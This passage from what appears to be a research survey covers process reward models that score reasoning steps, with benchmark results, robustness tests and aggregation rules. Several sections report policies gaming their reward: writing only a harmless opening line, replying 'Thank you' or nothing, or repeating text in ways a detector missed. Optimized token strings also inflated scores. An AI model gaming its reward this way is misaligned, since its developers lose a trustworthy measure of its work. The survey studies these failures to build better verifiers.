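Research-level proofs are harder to check because they can depend on theorems that few people know. First Proof is a set of research-level questions that call for full proofs. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians who wrote the questions also graded the answers. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) compared four ways of checking 21 AI-written proofs for these questions, 11 valid and 10 invalid.

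Sun's own method divides a proof into small deductions and has a language model write each one out in full. For each one, the model must record which facts come from the proof, which come from outside and what supports the outside ones. It can then mark the step as verified, flawed or still open. If it finds a flaw, it rechecks whether the problem is real or just a matter of wording. The method accepts the proof only when the model has verified every step. It rejects the proof after a confirmed flaw or five rounds without progress, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the model has found an error.

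The table gives averages over three runs. For an invalid proof, the method also had to identify a faulty step.

| Method | Invalid proofs approved (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Sun's step-level method | 0 | 3 | 18 |

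Dividing the proof into sentences already gave 18 correct verdicts. The full method also gave 18, but with one fewer false approval and one more false rejection. That is better for someone who wants to publish a theorem, since a false approval can let a wrong result through, while a false rejection requires a second look. But zero false approvals among ten invalid proofs is not strong evidence of safety, because a method that approved a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

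The false rejections came from unstated conventions. Two proofs of the same result divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but specialists in the area normally assume that they are positive. In a third proof, experts assumed that a certain group was linear, but the model did not. The model accepted the third proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's conditions. The model and the experts differed over how much a step may leave out, as the human raters in earlier sections did among themselves.

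Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when asked simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The proofs and expert comments were already public, and Sun suspects the model learned about them in training. Either way, the study doesn't show that such detailed checking is necessary.

### Outside mathematics

Far less is known about other subjects. The broadest test of the first-error task is LSR-Ben, which has 3,595 solutions in biology, chemistry, physics, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked each solution, and if they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise their marks. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators still had no majority.

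The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench and the average over LSR-Ben's nine subjects. The first three models used extended reasoning.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 |

All five models did worse outside mathematics, and the mathematical PRM's score fell the most. VersaPRM, whose training covered other subjects, scored close to the mathematical PRM with about a ninth of the parameters. Even Gemini-3.8-flash's scores ranged from 50 on deductive reasoning to 76 on inductive reasoning.

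Sun and colleagues also examined the errors that the four best PRMs and the four best language models made on flawed solutions, this time without extended reasoning. On average, the PRMs accepted the first wrong step in 53% of cases and flagged an earlier step in 23%, so they found the right step about a quarter of the time. The language models found it about 45% of the time but were more likely than the PRMs to flag a step too early, which GPT-5.5 did in 42% of cases. PRMs did worst on errors of knowledge, missing 67% of them, compared with 29% for the language models. A PRM trained on mathematical solutions has had little chance to learn which claims about biology are false.

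A good score on inserted errors evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 on a biology version of PRMBench, which uses inserted errors, and this was higher than its score on the original mathematics version. On LSR-Ben's natural errors in biology, it scored 33.6. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much easier inserted errors are to find.

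On DeltaBench, which covers science, code and general reasoning, Wang and colleagues measured a step-level balanced F1 of 61.5 for their three-model jury and 58.4 for Opus 4.6. Both scored much higher on Hard2Verify, at 82.3 and 73.7 respectively. *MedPRMBench* (2026) and part of MR-Ben test medicine. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes MR-Ben as also covering physics and logic. All of these tests use questions for which annotators can agree on a wrong step. Explanations of a policy choice or a reading of a poem may not have such a step, so a verifier's score on physics problems is weak evidence of how well it would judge them.

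## Do step scores follow the logic or its appearance?

A process reward model can give correct steps high scores without following the reasoning, because correct steps may also look different from wrong ones, for example by using more standard phrasing. Accuracy on unaltered solutions can't show whether the scores depend on logic or appearance, so researchers edit the solutions and measure how the scores change.

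Some edits change a step's wording but not its meaning, and these should not change its score. "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $20" and "After the $4 discount, the $24 becomes $20" are an example. Other edits break the reasoning, such as changing the $20 to $21, and these should lower the score. A good test needs both kinds, because a PRM that gave every step 0.5 would pass a test made only of rewordings, and one that penalized every edit would pass a test made only of errors.

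### Edits to wording and to logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o wrote and checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed by hand the cases with the largest score changes. They tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They used the lowest step score as the solution's score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table gives the mean change.

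| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in the solution | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | unclear | −0.07 | −0.20 |

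Rewording hardly affected either PRM's scores, and changing the numbers had the largest effect. In one example, Jeff's work is 3 miles away in the original question and 8 miles away in the edited one, but the solution still uses 3. Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 on average, so the solutions must have started with an average score of at least 0.85 and lost nearly all of it. The PRM could have detected the mismatch just by comparing the numbers in the question with those in the solution, so the fall doesn't prove that it followed the reasoning.

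A false assumption is harder to detect from a solution's appearance. In the paper's example, a solution about remainders is altered to assume, falsely, that two numbers are both greater than 20. Qwen's PRM scored most solutions altered in this way much lower, but it barely changed its scores for a substantial number of them. Skywork's PRM changed its scores much less on average.

Part of that difference may come from what the two PRMs measure. Qwen's looks for the first error, while Skywork's estimates the chance of success. If the rest of the solution never uses the false assumption, it can still reach the right answer, so the estimated chance of success should barely fall. Skywork's small change in score shows that it failed to detect an incorrect statement, but not necessarily that good style misled it.

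Tiwari and colleagues report contradictory results for unrelated questions. They write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalized the mismatch, with most scores falling by about 0.8, and that Qwen's largely did not. In their table of means, however, Qwen's scores fall more. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the swap test is poor evidence about which PRM's scores depend more on the question.

### Longer steps

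Studies disagree on whether PRMs ignore wordiness. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more verbosely. The longer versions consistently got higher scores. The results may differ because the studies used different PRMs or lengthened the text in different ways. Duplicating text is a cruder change than adding the extra phrases in Tiwari and colleagues' examples.

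Zheng and colleagues correct the scores by training a second network to estimate the part of each score that comes from length and wordy style. They add random noise to this network's input so that it can't rely much on the content of the step. Training rewards correlation with length in the second network's output and penalizes it in the PRM's output. The final score is the PRM's score minus the estimated bias and a small penalty for each token.

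When the PRM chose the best of 16 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were about 41% shorter. A plain length penalty raised accuracy only to 58.2%. With two weaker policies, the full correction added about one percentage point.

The experiment with lengthened steps is the direct evidence that the original PRM was biased. Better selection alone doesn't prove this. If a policy's longer solutions are more often wrong, penalizing length will improve selection even when the PRM gives short and long versions of the same step the same score.

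### Repeated and reordered steps

A solution's appearance also includes its structure. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tests three edits meant to leave the answer and the validity of the reasoning unchanged. Step inflation adds steps that repeat what the solution has already established. Reordering moves steps that don't depend on each other, such as the first two in "a = 6, b = 4, a + b = 10". The third edit adds phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

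The test set had 4,687 solutions to math problems. The researchers had planted errors in about half of the solutions they generated. They scored each solution by averaging its step scores, then measured how far the correlation between score and correctness fell and how often a solution's score rose by more than 10%, for example from 0.50 to above 0.55.

| PRM | Correlation before | Fall with extra steps | Fall with reordering | Scores raised by extra steps | Scores raised by reordering |
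|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores barely correlated with correctness before the edits. For the other PRMs, confident phrases had the least effect, lowering the correlation by no more than 0.020. This agrees with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that wording has little effect, but both structural edits lowered the correlation considerably.

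Simple arithmetic explains some of the effect of extra steps. If a solution has k steps and someone adds m more, and the scores of the original steps stay the same, its average changes by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Suppose five steps average 0.60 because one of them is wrong. Adding two accurate restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.70. Even if the PRM judged all seven steps correctly, averaging lets the true but useless steps dilute the error. Qwen's 47.6% is therefore weak evidence that its individual step scores are wrong.

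Math-Shepherd's result is harder to explain this way. Extra steps lowered its mean score by just 0.027 but reduced its correlation with correctness by a third. Neutral filler reduced the correlation by only 0.012, so added length alone wasn't the cause.

Reordering is a better test of the step scores because it adds nothing. Shihab and colleagues explain its effect as random noise. If noise is unrelated to both the original score and correctness, it widens the spread of scores and weakens the correlation:

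new correlation = old correlation × √(variance of original scores / (variance of original scores + variance of noise))

The noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to lower Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. The researchers' plot suggests a different explanation. After reordering, the scores of flawed solutions rose towards those of correct ones, which stayed about the same. That change is related to correctness, so it isn't the kind of noise the formula describes. It is also more harmful in practice, because it raises the scores of solutions a PRM should reject.

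Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and rejected 11.3% of those with reordered steps as invalid, mainly because the new order broke a dependency between steps. The researchers removed these solutions, but others probably remain among those the annotators didn't check. A PRM should give such solutions lower scores. But invalid reordering can't justify the increases from Math-Shepherd, which raised the scores of nearly a third of solutions by more than 10%.

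The researchers also asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether each solution was entirely correct. Before any edits, its judgments had a correlation of 0.340 with correctness, lower than that of four of the PRMs, but no edit reduced the correlation by more than 0.014. Combining the two kinds of judge did not reliably detect the edits. A warning system based on the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and the Llama model's score caught 19% of solutions with extra steps and 34% of reordered ones, with false alarms on 5% to 6% of unedited solutions.

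### Missing and mismatched questions

Another way to test a PRM is to change the question but keep the solution the same. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* found that removing the question usually changed the scores less than replacing it with another question or changing its numbers. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem.

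They also measured the effect on choosing answers. A small Llama policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a PRM picked one. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the PRM saw | Accuracy of its choices |
|---|---|
| The correct question and the solutions | 33.0% |
| The solutions only | 31.1% |
| An unrelated question and the solutions | 23.2% |
| No PRM, one solution per problem | 24.8% |

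Hiding the question from the process reward model (PRM) removed less than a quarter of the PRM's benefit, but showing it an unrelated question instead removed the entire benefit. When a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from a stronger policy, hiding the question lowered accuracy only from 67.4% to 67.2%.

The large effect of an unrelated question shows that the PRM uses the question when there is one. Removing the question may remove little information, because the solution often repeats the important parts of it. In the pens example, the solution mentions the number of pens, their total price and the discount.

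The PRM tends to give a coherent solution nearly the same score when the question is removed. This is a weakness, because without the question, nothing shows whether the solution solves the right problem. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with changed numbers is a more useful test for ordinary use, when the question is present. Qwen's PRM detected most of the mismatches, while the proportional drop in Skywork's score was only about half as large.

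### Training a policy on the scores

A weakness that rarely matters in ordinary solutions can matter much more when a policy trains on the scores. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only a PRM's scores as the reward.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

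The researchers then measured how much of the Skywork reward depended on style. They had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 competition and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

of the gain.

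In one study, adding optimized strings of tokens to flawed solutions could greatly raise the smaller Skywork PRM's scores. The larger Skywork PRM was less vulnerable, and Qwen's PRM resisted the attack.

In Tiwari and colleagues' table, both PRMs reacted to changed numbers and overlooked rephrasing, the opposite of what a fluency detector should do. Qwen's PRM also reacted strongly to most false assumptions, which don't make a solution less fluent. These results make the paper's conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning hard to accept as a general description.

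The opening sentence contains no error, so a high score for correctness is reasonable, and the collapse with Qwen's PRM doesn't show that fluency misled it. The mistake was to use correctness as the only reward, since a policy can avoid all errors by making no claims. A reward that also required progress, or a correct final answer, would have rewarded the policy for continuing.

The Skywork result is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but it has limits too. They didn't report the effect of rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions, which would show how much rephrasing generally changes this smaller PRM's scores; the −0.02 in the table is for the 7-billion-parameter version. Training also selects text for its unusually high score, and almost any change to such text is likely to lower the score somewhat. The policy rarely solved a problem, so the 57% of the gain that remained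 after rephrasing isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

The choice of policy and problems made failure more likely. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve very few AIME problems, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, scores can only rank wrong solutions against each other. The experiment shows that a policy's reward can rise without any improvement in its answers, but not how often this would happen with a stronger policy or with problems the policy can sometimes solve.

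### Training against planted errors

One response to these weaknesses is to train the PRM on errors designed to get past it. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, did this with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. One, the generator, rewrites a correct step to contain an error, and the other, the PRM, judges whether the result is correct. The PRM earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. The generator's reward depends on both the step and the verdict:

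| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | correct | +1 |
| Wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Still correct | either | −1 |

A program decides whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the original. Among other things, it checks whether the two are mathematically equivalent, whether their numbers match and whether the units make sense. It also requires the two steps to be similar in length and content, so the generator can't succeed by writing something unrelated. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator.

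The errors became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later, it calculated the probabilities for two cases correctly but gave them equal weight when averaging, although one case was twice as likely as the other. Every calculation in that step looks right, so the PRM can find the mistake only by checking the step against the problem.

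The researchers used the PRM to guide four language models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM, and 5.3 points on problems unlike those used in training. But some of the averages in the paper don't match the individual results. Weighting each benchmark and model equally gives an average gain of about 2.3 points. The largest gains, about 5 points, were on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the new PRM was no better than the earlier one.

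The adversarially trained PRM also worked well as a training reward. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using the earlier PRM and 80.0% using only the correctness of final answers. These results look very different from Tiwari and colleagues', but Juneja and colleagues combined the PRM's scores with a reward for the right final answer and started with a much larger policy that could already solve 76.8% of the problems. The comparison suggests that combining the two rewards can work, but it doesn't show that adversarial training would have prevented the earlier failures.

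*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game to train a critic that writes a short analysis before judging a step. A planted error counts only if another model reaches the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and never from the altered one. Like a hard Monte Carlo label, this rule excludes errors that the other model can sometimes correct.

After two rounds, the critic's balanced accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. The improvement depended on the generator and critic being fairly evenly matched. When the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, another round of training lowered accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the final improvement by pairing the generator with an earlier critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

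Both methods train a model to detect more errors, but neither paper tests whether the scores stay the same when someone rephrases, lengthens or reorders a correct solution. A model could get better at finding planted errors and still give wordier steps higher scores.

Juneja and colleagues also found errors that their PRM kept missing. In one solution, the policy used the alternating series test, a standard way to show that an infinite sum converges, on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. In another, it applied Jensen's inequality to a function that doesn't meet the necessary condition over the whole range. The researchers suspect that their generator was too small to produce this kind of error. Both solutions name a familiar theorem and apply it in its usual form, but skip the check that would have shown it doesn't apply.

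## What do sentence scores miss about the explanation as a whole?

Even when every sentence score is right, developers have to combine the scores to compare two explanations, and the rule they choose can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose a process reward model gives the three sentences of a short explanation 0.80 each, and gives the six sentences of a longer one 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95. The longer explanation ranks higher if developers average the scores (0.875 to 0.80), but the shorter one ranks higher if they use the lowest score (0.80 to 0.50).

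| Rule | Short explanation | Long explanation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 5.25 | long |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.88 | long |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.39 | short |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.50 | short |
| Last sentence | 0.80 | 0.95 | long |

Summing positive scores rewards length. Ten poor sentences scoring 0.30 each total 3.00, while three good ones scoring 0.95 each total only 2.85. Taking the mean removes that advantage but lets easy sentences offset a serious error. One model whose solutions appear in Hard2Verify got more than half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct, so the mean would overstate how well it did.

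If each score is the probability that a sentence is correct given that all the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole explanation is correct. The product also falls with length, so ten sentences scored 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60, even if some of them are harmless restatements. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, as a milder alternative to the minimum. In the example, the geometric mean puts the long explanation ahead again, by 0.85 to 0.80.

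If an explanation's score is the minimum of its sentence scores, adding a sentence can never raise it, so a policy trained on that score does best by writing little. The last sentence's score doesn't reflect the rest of the explanation unless the process reward model (PRM) has learned to lower later scores for earlier errors. *Beyond the First Error* ranks whole solutions by their last score.

### Credit from the worst step

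The choice of rule matters even more in training. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue for the minimum instead:

credit of a step = the lowest reward in the response, if the step comes no later than the one with that reward; otherwise 0

One training example has three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The process reward model (PRM) gave them rewards of 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. If each step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, the first step gets 2.54 and all six solving steps get negative credit. Even the fourth step, which the PRM scored at 0.90, gets −0.17 because the later rewards add up to −1.07. Training on these credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely, until the policy plans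 but doesn't solve the problem.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by giving low rewards more weight and then adding up as usual:

new reward = reward × exp(−reward/T) / (sum over all steps of exp(−reward/T))

This gets closer to the exact rule as T gets smaller. With T = 1, all nine steps in the example get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty, −0.32.

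The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and the average fell to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum reward, the average rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers. On one of the benchmarks, runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as runs that rewarded only correct final answers.

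This is good evidence against summing a PRM's rewards. It is weaker evidence that using the minimum assigns blame to the right step, because the exact minimum rule gives the same credit to every step up to and including the worst one. The rule therefore penalizes a sound opening sentence as heavily as the error.

The minimum didn't prevent failure either. At step 270, the policy trained only on the PRM's rewards began to write replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the PRM scored them highly. Like the opening line that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write, such a reply contains no mistake, and the score from a PRM that reads from left to right can't reflect that nothing follows. Every run that relied on the PRM alone failed this way.

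Spreading weight more evenly across an explanation's prefixes may work better when the explanation has several errors. Jia and colleagues weight each prefix by its error probability. They found that more even weights improved error-finding on olympiad problems but worsened it on primary-school problems. They attribute the difference to the larger number of errors in solutions to hard problems.

### Faults that belong to no single sentence

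No rule for combining sentence scores can recover something that none of them measured. If the pens explanation stopped after "That is over $20, so the discount applies", both of its sentences would be true and useful, but it wouldn't answer the question. A missing caveat is harder to notice because the text looks finished. For example, five sentences recommending a drug could all be true but fail to mention that it is dangerous in combination with another medicine the patient takes. Attribution doesn't help, because it only divides the score among the sentences present. This is why Wu and colleagues had raters judge missing information for the whole answer.

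A contradiction involves a pair of sentences. A PRM can lower the second sentence's score when it appears, but the first may be the false one. Checking every pair separately soon takes a lot of compute. An explanation of 144 sentences, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' sample, has 10,296 pairs.

*General Purpose Verification* gives an example that combines several of these faults. Mr. Benson buys 12 concert tickets at $40 each and gets 5% off every ticket after the tenth. The solution begins with a correct but irrelevant calculation of what another customer paid. It puts the discount at $2 per ticket and, one line later, at $0.02. It then calculates $480 minus $4 as $478, but concludes that Mr. Benson paid $476. That answer is correct, so a reward based only on the final answer would give the solution full marks.

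The paper's method checks relevance, arithmetic and consistency separately, and measures how predictable each step is to the language model. The paper uses the combined score to pick one of 40 explanations for each problem. On primary-school mathematics, the picks were right 45.9% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the most predictable explanation and 29.2% for a random one. The combined score beat predictability alone on six of nine datasets. These results show that the checks help select answers, but not that each check finds the fault it was designed for.

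Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps also make reward models trained on outcomes less accurate. Jia and colleagues tested this by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in their training data with flawed ones that were still labeled correct. The average F1 score on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so their method tolerated a moderate number of such cases.

Redundancy is common in long explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) divided the 1,236 explanations in the DeltaBench dataset, discussed earlier, into sections. Human annotators marked each section separately for correctness and usefulness. On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 68% of the passages in which the model reflected on its work didn't lead to the right answer. The researchers had selected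 explanations likely to contain errors, so the figures for ordinary ones may be lower.

A sentence's usefulness often depends on what comes later. A process reward model could in principle recognize that a calculation repeats an earlier one, but when a policy starts a new approach, the text so far may not show whether that approach will prove useful.

### Linking steps to their premises

Sentences also depend on one another. Mukherjee and colleagues have a language model list each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify that step. They do this to separate accumulation errors, such as "So the pens cost $21", from errors in the step itself.

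The model then checks the step's calculations in isolation and its logic only against those premises. Finally, a program follows the links and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passes both checks but rests on a faulty premise. In the pens example, sentence 5 would link to the bad subtraction in sentence 4. A later remark that the pens would have cost $24 without the discount would link only to sentence 1 and keep its good mark.

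The table shows the percentage of steps that two models classified correctly in flawed solutions to primary-school problems.

| Kind of step | Llama 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Error in the step itself | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

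The largest gain by far is on accumulation errors. Some of that gain probably comes from the new method's use of a program to recognize this category, which the ordinary method asks the model to do. The improvement on errors within a step is better evidence that removing irrelevant text helps.

Mukherjee and colleagues report overall gains of 6 to 16 percentage points, but their individual results vary more widely. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 17.5 points on primary-school problems, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 5.3 points on competition problems. The smaller model also wrongly flagged errors more often in fully correct solutions to primary-school problems, where its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

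The method depends on finding the right premises, since a missing one can make a sound step look unjustified. The larger models found more than 90% of the premises on most of the datasets, and their results usually changed little when they were given the reference premises instead. Another language model, o1-preview, supplied the reference premises and error labels. When the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its premises in four and its error labels in five.

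### Modeling errors and repairs

Premise links show how an error spreads, but not what happens when the policy fixes it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, treats an explanation as being in one of two states. It is valid if the current line of argument has no unresolved error, and invalid otherwise. For each step, the PRM predicts a break probability, the chance that the step makes a valid state invalid, and a repair probability, the chance that it makes an invalid state valid again:

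P(valid after the step) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair

Suppose the pens explanation is certainly valid before sentence 4, which has a break probability of 0.9. The probability of a valid state falls to 0.10. If the policy then writes "Wait, $24 minus $4 is $20", with a break probability of 0 and a repair probability of 0.8, the probability of a valid state rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.82.

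If the repair probability is always zero, the formula reduces to the product rule, which multiplies (1 − break) over all the steps, and the score can never recover. The PRM in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) behaves similarly, since its reward drops at the first error and stays low afterwards. This suits solutions in which the policy never revisits its work.

The new PRM learns from a fifth of the human-labeled solutions in PRM800K and from a larger number of solutions labeled only by outcome. The step labels train the intermediate states, while the outcome labels train the final state and, through the formula, every earlier break and repair probability. PRM800K contains little information about repairs because its raters mostly stopped at the first error, so the model has to learn about them largely from outcomes. But a right answer may mean either that the policy repaired an error or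 that it never made one, and training on it generally lowers the break probabilities and raises the repair probabilities together.

The researchers tested what repair adds by fixing its probability at zero.

| Test | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished solutions, accuracy | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Choosing which unfinished solutions to continue, accuracy | 72.2 | 68.9 |
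| ProcessBench, F1 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Training a policy, accuracy | 65.4 | 63.2 |

Repair helped most when the PRM guided a search through unfinished solutions. If a score can't recover after an error, the search may drop a solution that has already corrected it. ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error, so a small effect there is expected. In policy training, the version without repair scored almost the same as training on final answers alone, which reached 63.0.

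### Sentences the policy takes back

Whether a retracted sentence should keep its low score depends on what the score measures. "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $21" is false even if the policy corrects it in the next line, so a correctness score should stay low. A score for the current state of the argument should rise again after the correction.

Confusing the two can make a PRM look worse than it is. *Beyond the First Error* tested three PRMs on solutions with right answers. Some of these solutions had no errors, and others had errors that the policy had corrected. The table gives the share of solutions each PRM classified as correct.

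| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork, 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 79% | 27% |

The paper treats the lower numbers as failures, which is right if the PRM is supposed to judge a solution by its conclusion. But a PRM that rejects any solution containing a false step is doing what its developers trained it to do.

The paper's own labels mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation) and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach (error cessation). OpenAI's o1 labeled the steps using these rules, and human reviewers accepted 96% of its labels. A PRM trained on these labels had a step-level F1 score of 0.83 on the paper's test, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative.

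The labels after the first error seem to have helped mainly by increasing the total number of labels. When the researchers dropped them and added more solutions to make up for the loss, the PRM did equally well at choosing among 64 solutions on one benchmark. On the other, the 2024 AIME, it got 17% right instead of 23%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

In long explanations, most mistakes don't affect the final answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide 1,260 explanations into steps, label the links between them and judge whether each step was correct. In the explanations from models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the policy had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. The 79.6% figure may be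 too high, because a wrong step would look unconnected if the labeling model missed its links. That model's F1 score for finding and classifying links was 0.65 on explanations that people had labeled.

A retracted sentence may still be correct. When policies explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were already correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Of the steps that policies commented on negatively, 46% were correct, compared with 78% of those they approved. A reward model that assigned blame to every retracted sentence would therefore penalize many correct ones.

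Some false sentences are deliberate. A proof by contradiction begins by assuming the opposite of what it aims to prove, and a search through several cases assumes each in turn. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of case search. They argue that a scorer should judge such an assumption by whether it is plausible or helps cover every case, not whether it is true.

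When a score is used as a training reward, its treatment of retractions also affects what the policy learns. Suppose each correct step earns 1, each wrong step earns 0, and training adds up the rewards. The policy can then learn to make mistakes and correct them, because each correction earns an extra point. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids this. If a mistake lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.10 and the correction restores it, the two rewards cancel out. If training uses the minimum step score instead of the sum, the correction earns nothing, because the retracted mistake is still the worst step.

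Xie and colleagues apply a filter to Monte Carlo labels that keeps the blame on the original step. Jia and colleagues instead suggest deleting retracted claims from the text before the PRM scores it. A step would then get credit if it lowered the estimated probability of an error. They present this as a possible extension and haven't tested it.

### Adding a score for the whole text

Developers can combine sentence scores with a score for the whole text. The whole-text score can cover completeness, overall coherence or the final answer, while the sentence scores show where the problems are.

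Cheng and colleagues tested a simple version by supplying the correct answers to about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and giving the policy an extra reward for getting those right. Training remained stable, and average accuracy rose from 49.3% with the PRM alone to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average over the other four rose by only 0.6 points. With two other base models, the extra reward added 2 to 3 points.

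The answer reward discourages empty replies, but it couldn't fix the problems caused by summing the PRM's step scores. Training with both rewards still collapsed at step 25.

An answer check also catches only wrong answers. In another run, with the PRM's rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. These responses passed the answer check, and the PRM didn't penalize the repetition, which was absent from its training data. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then tried withholding the answer reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

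## Do sentence scores show whether the explanation is how the model reached its answer?

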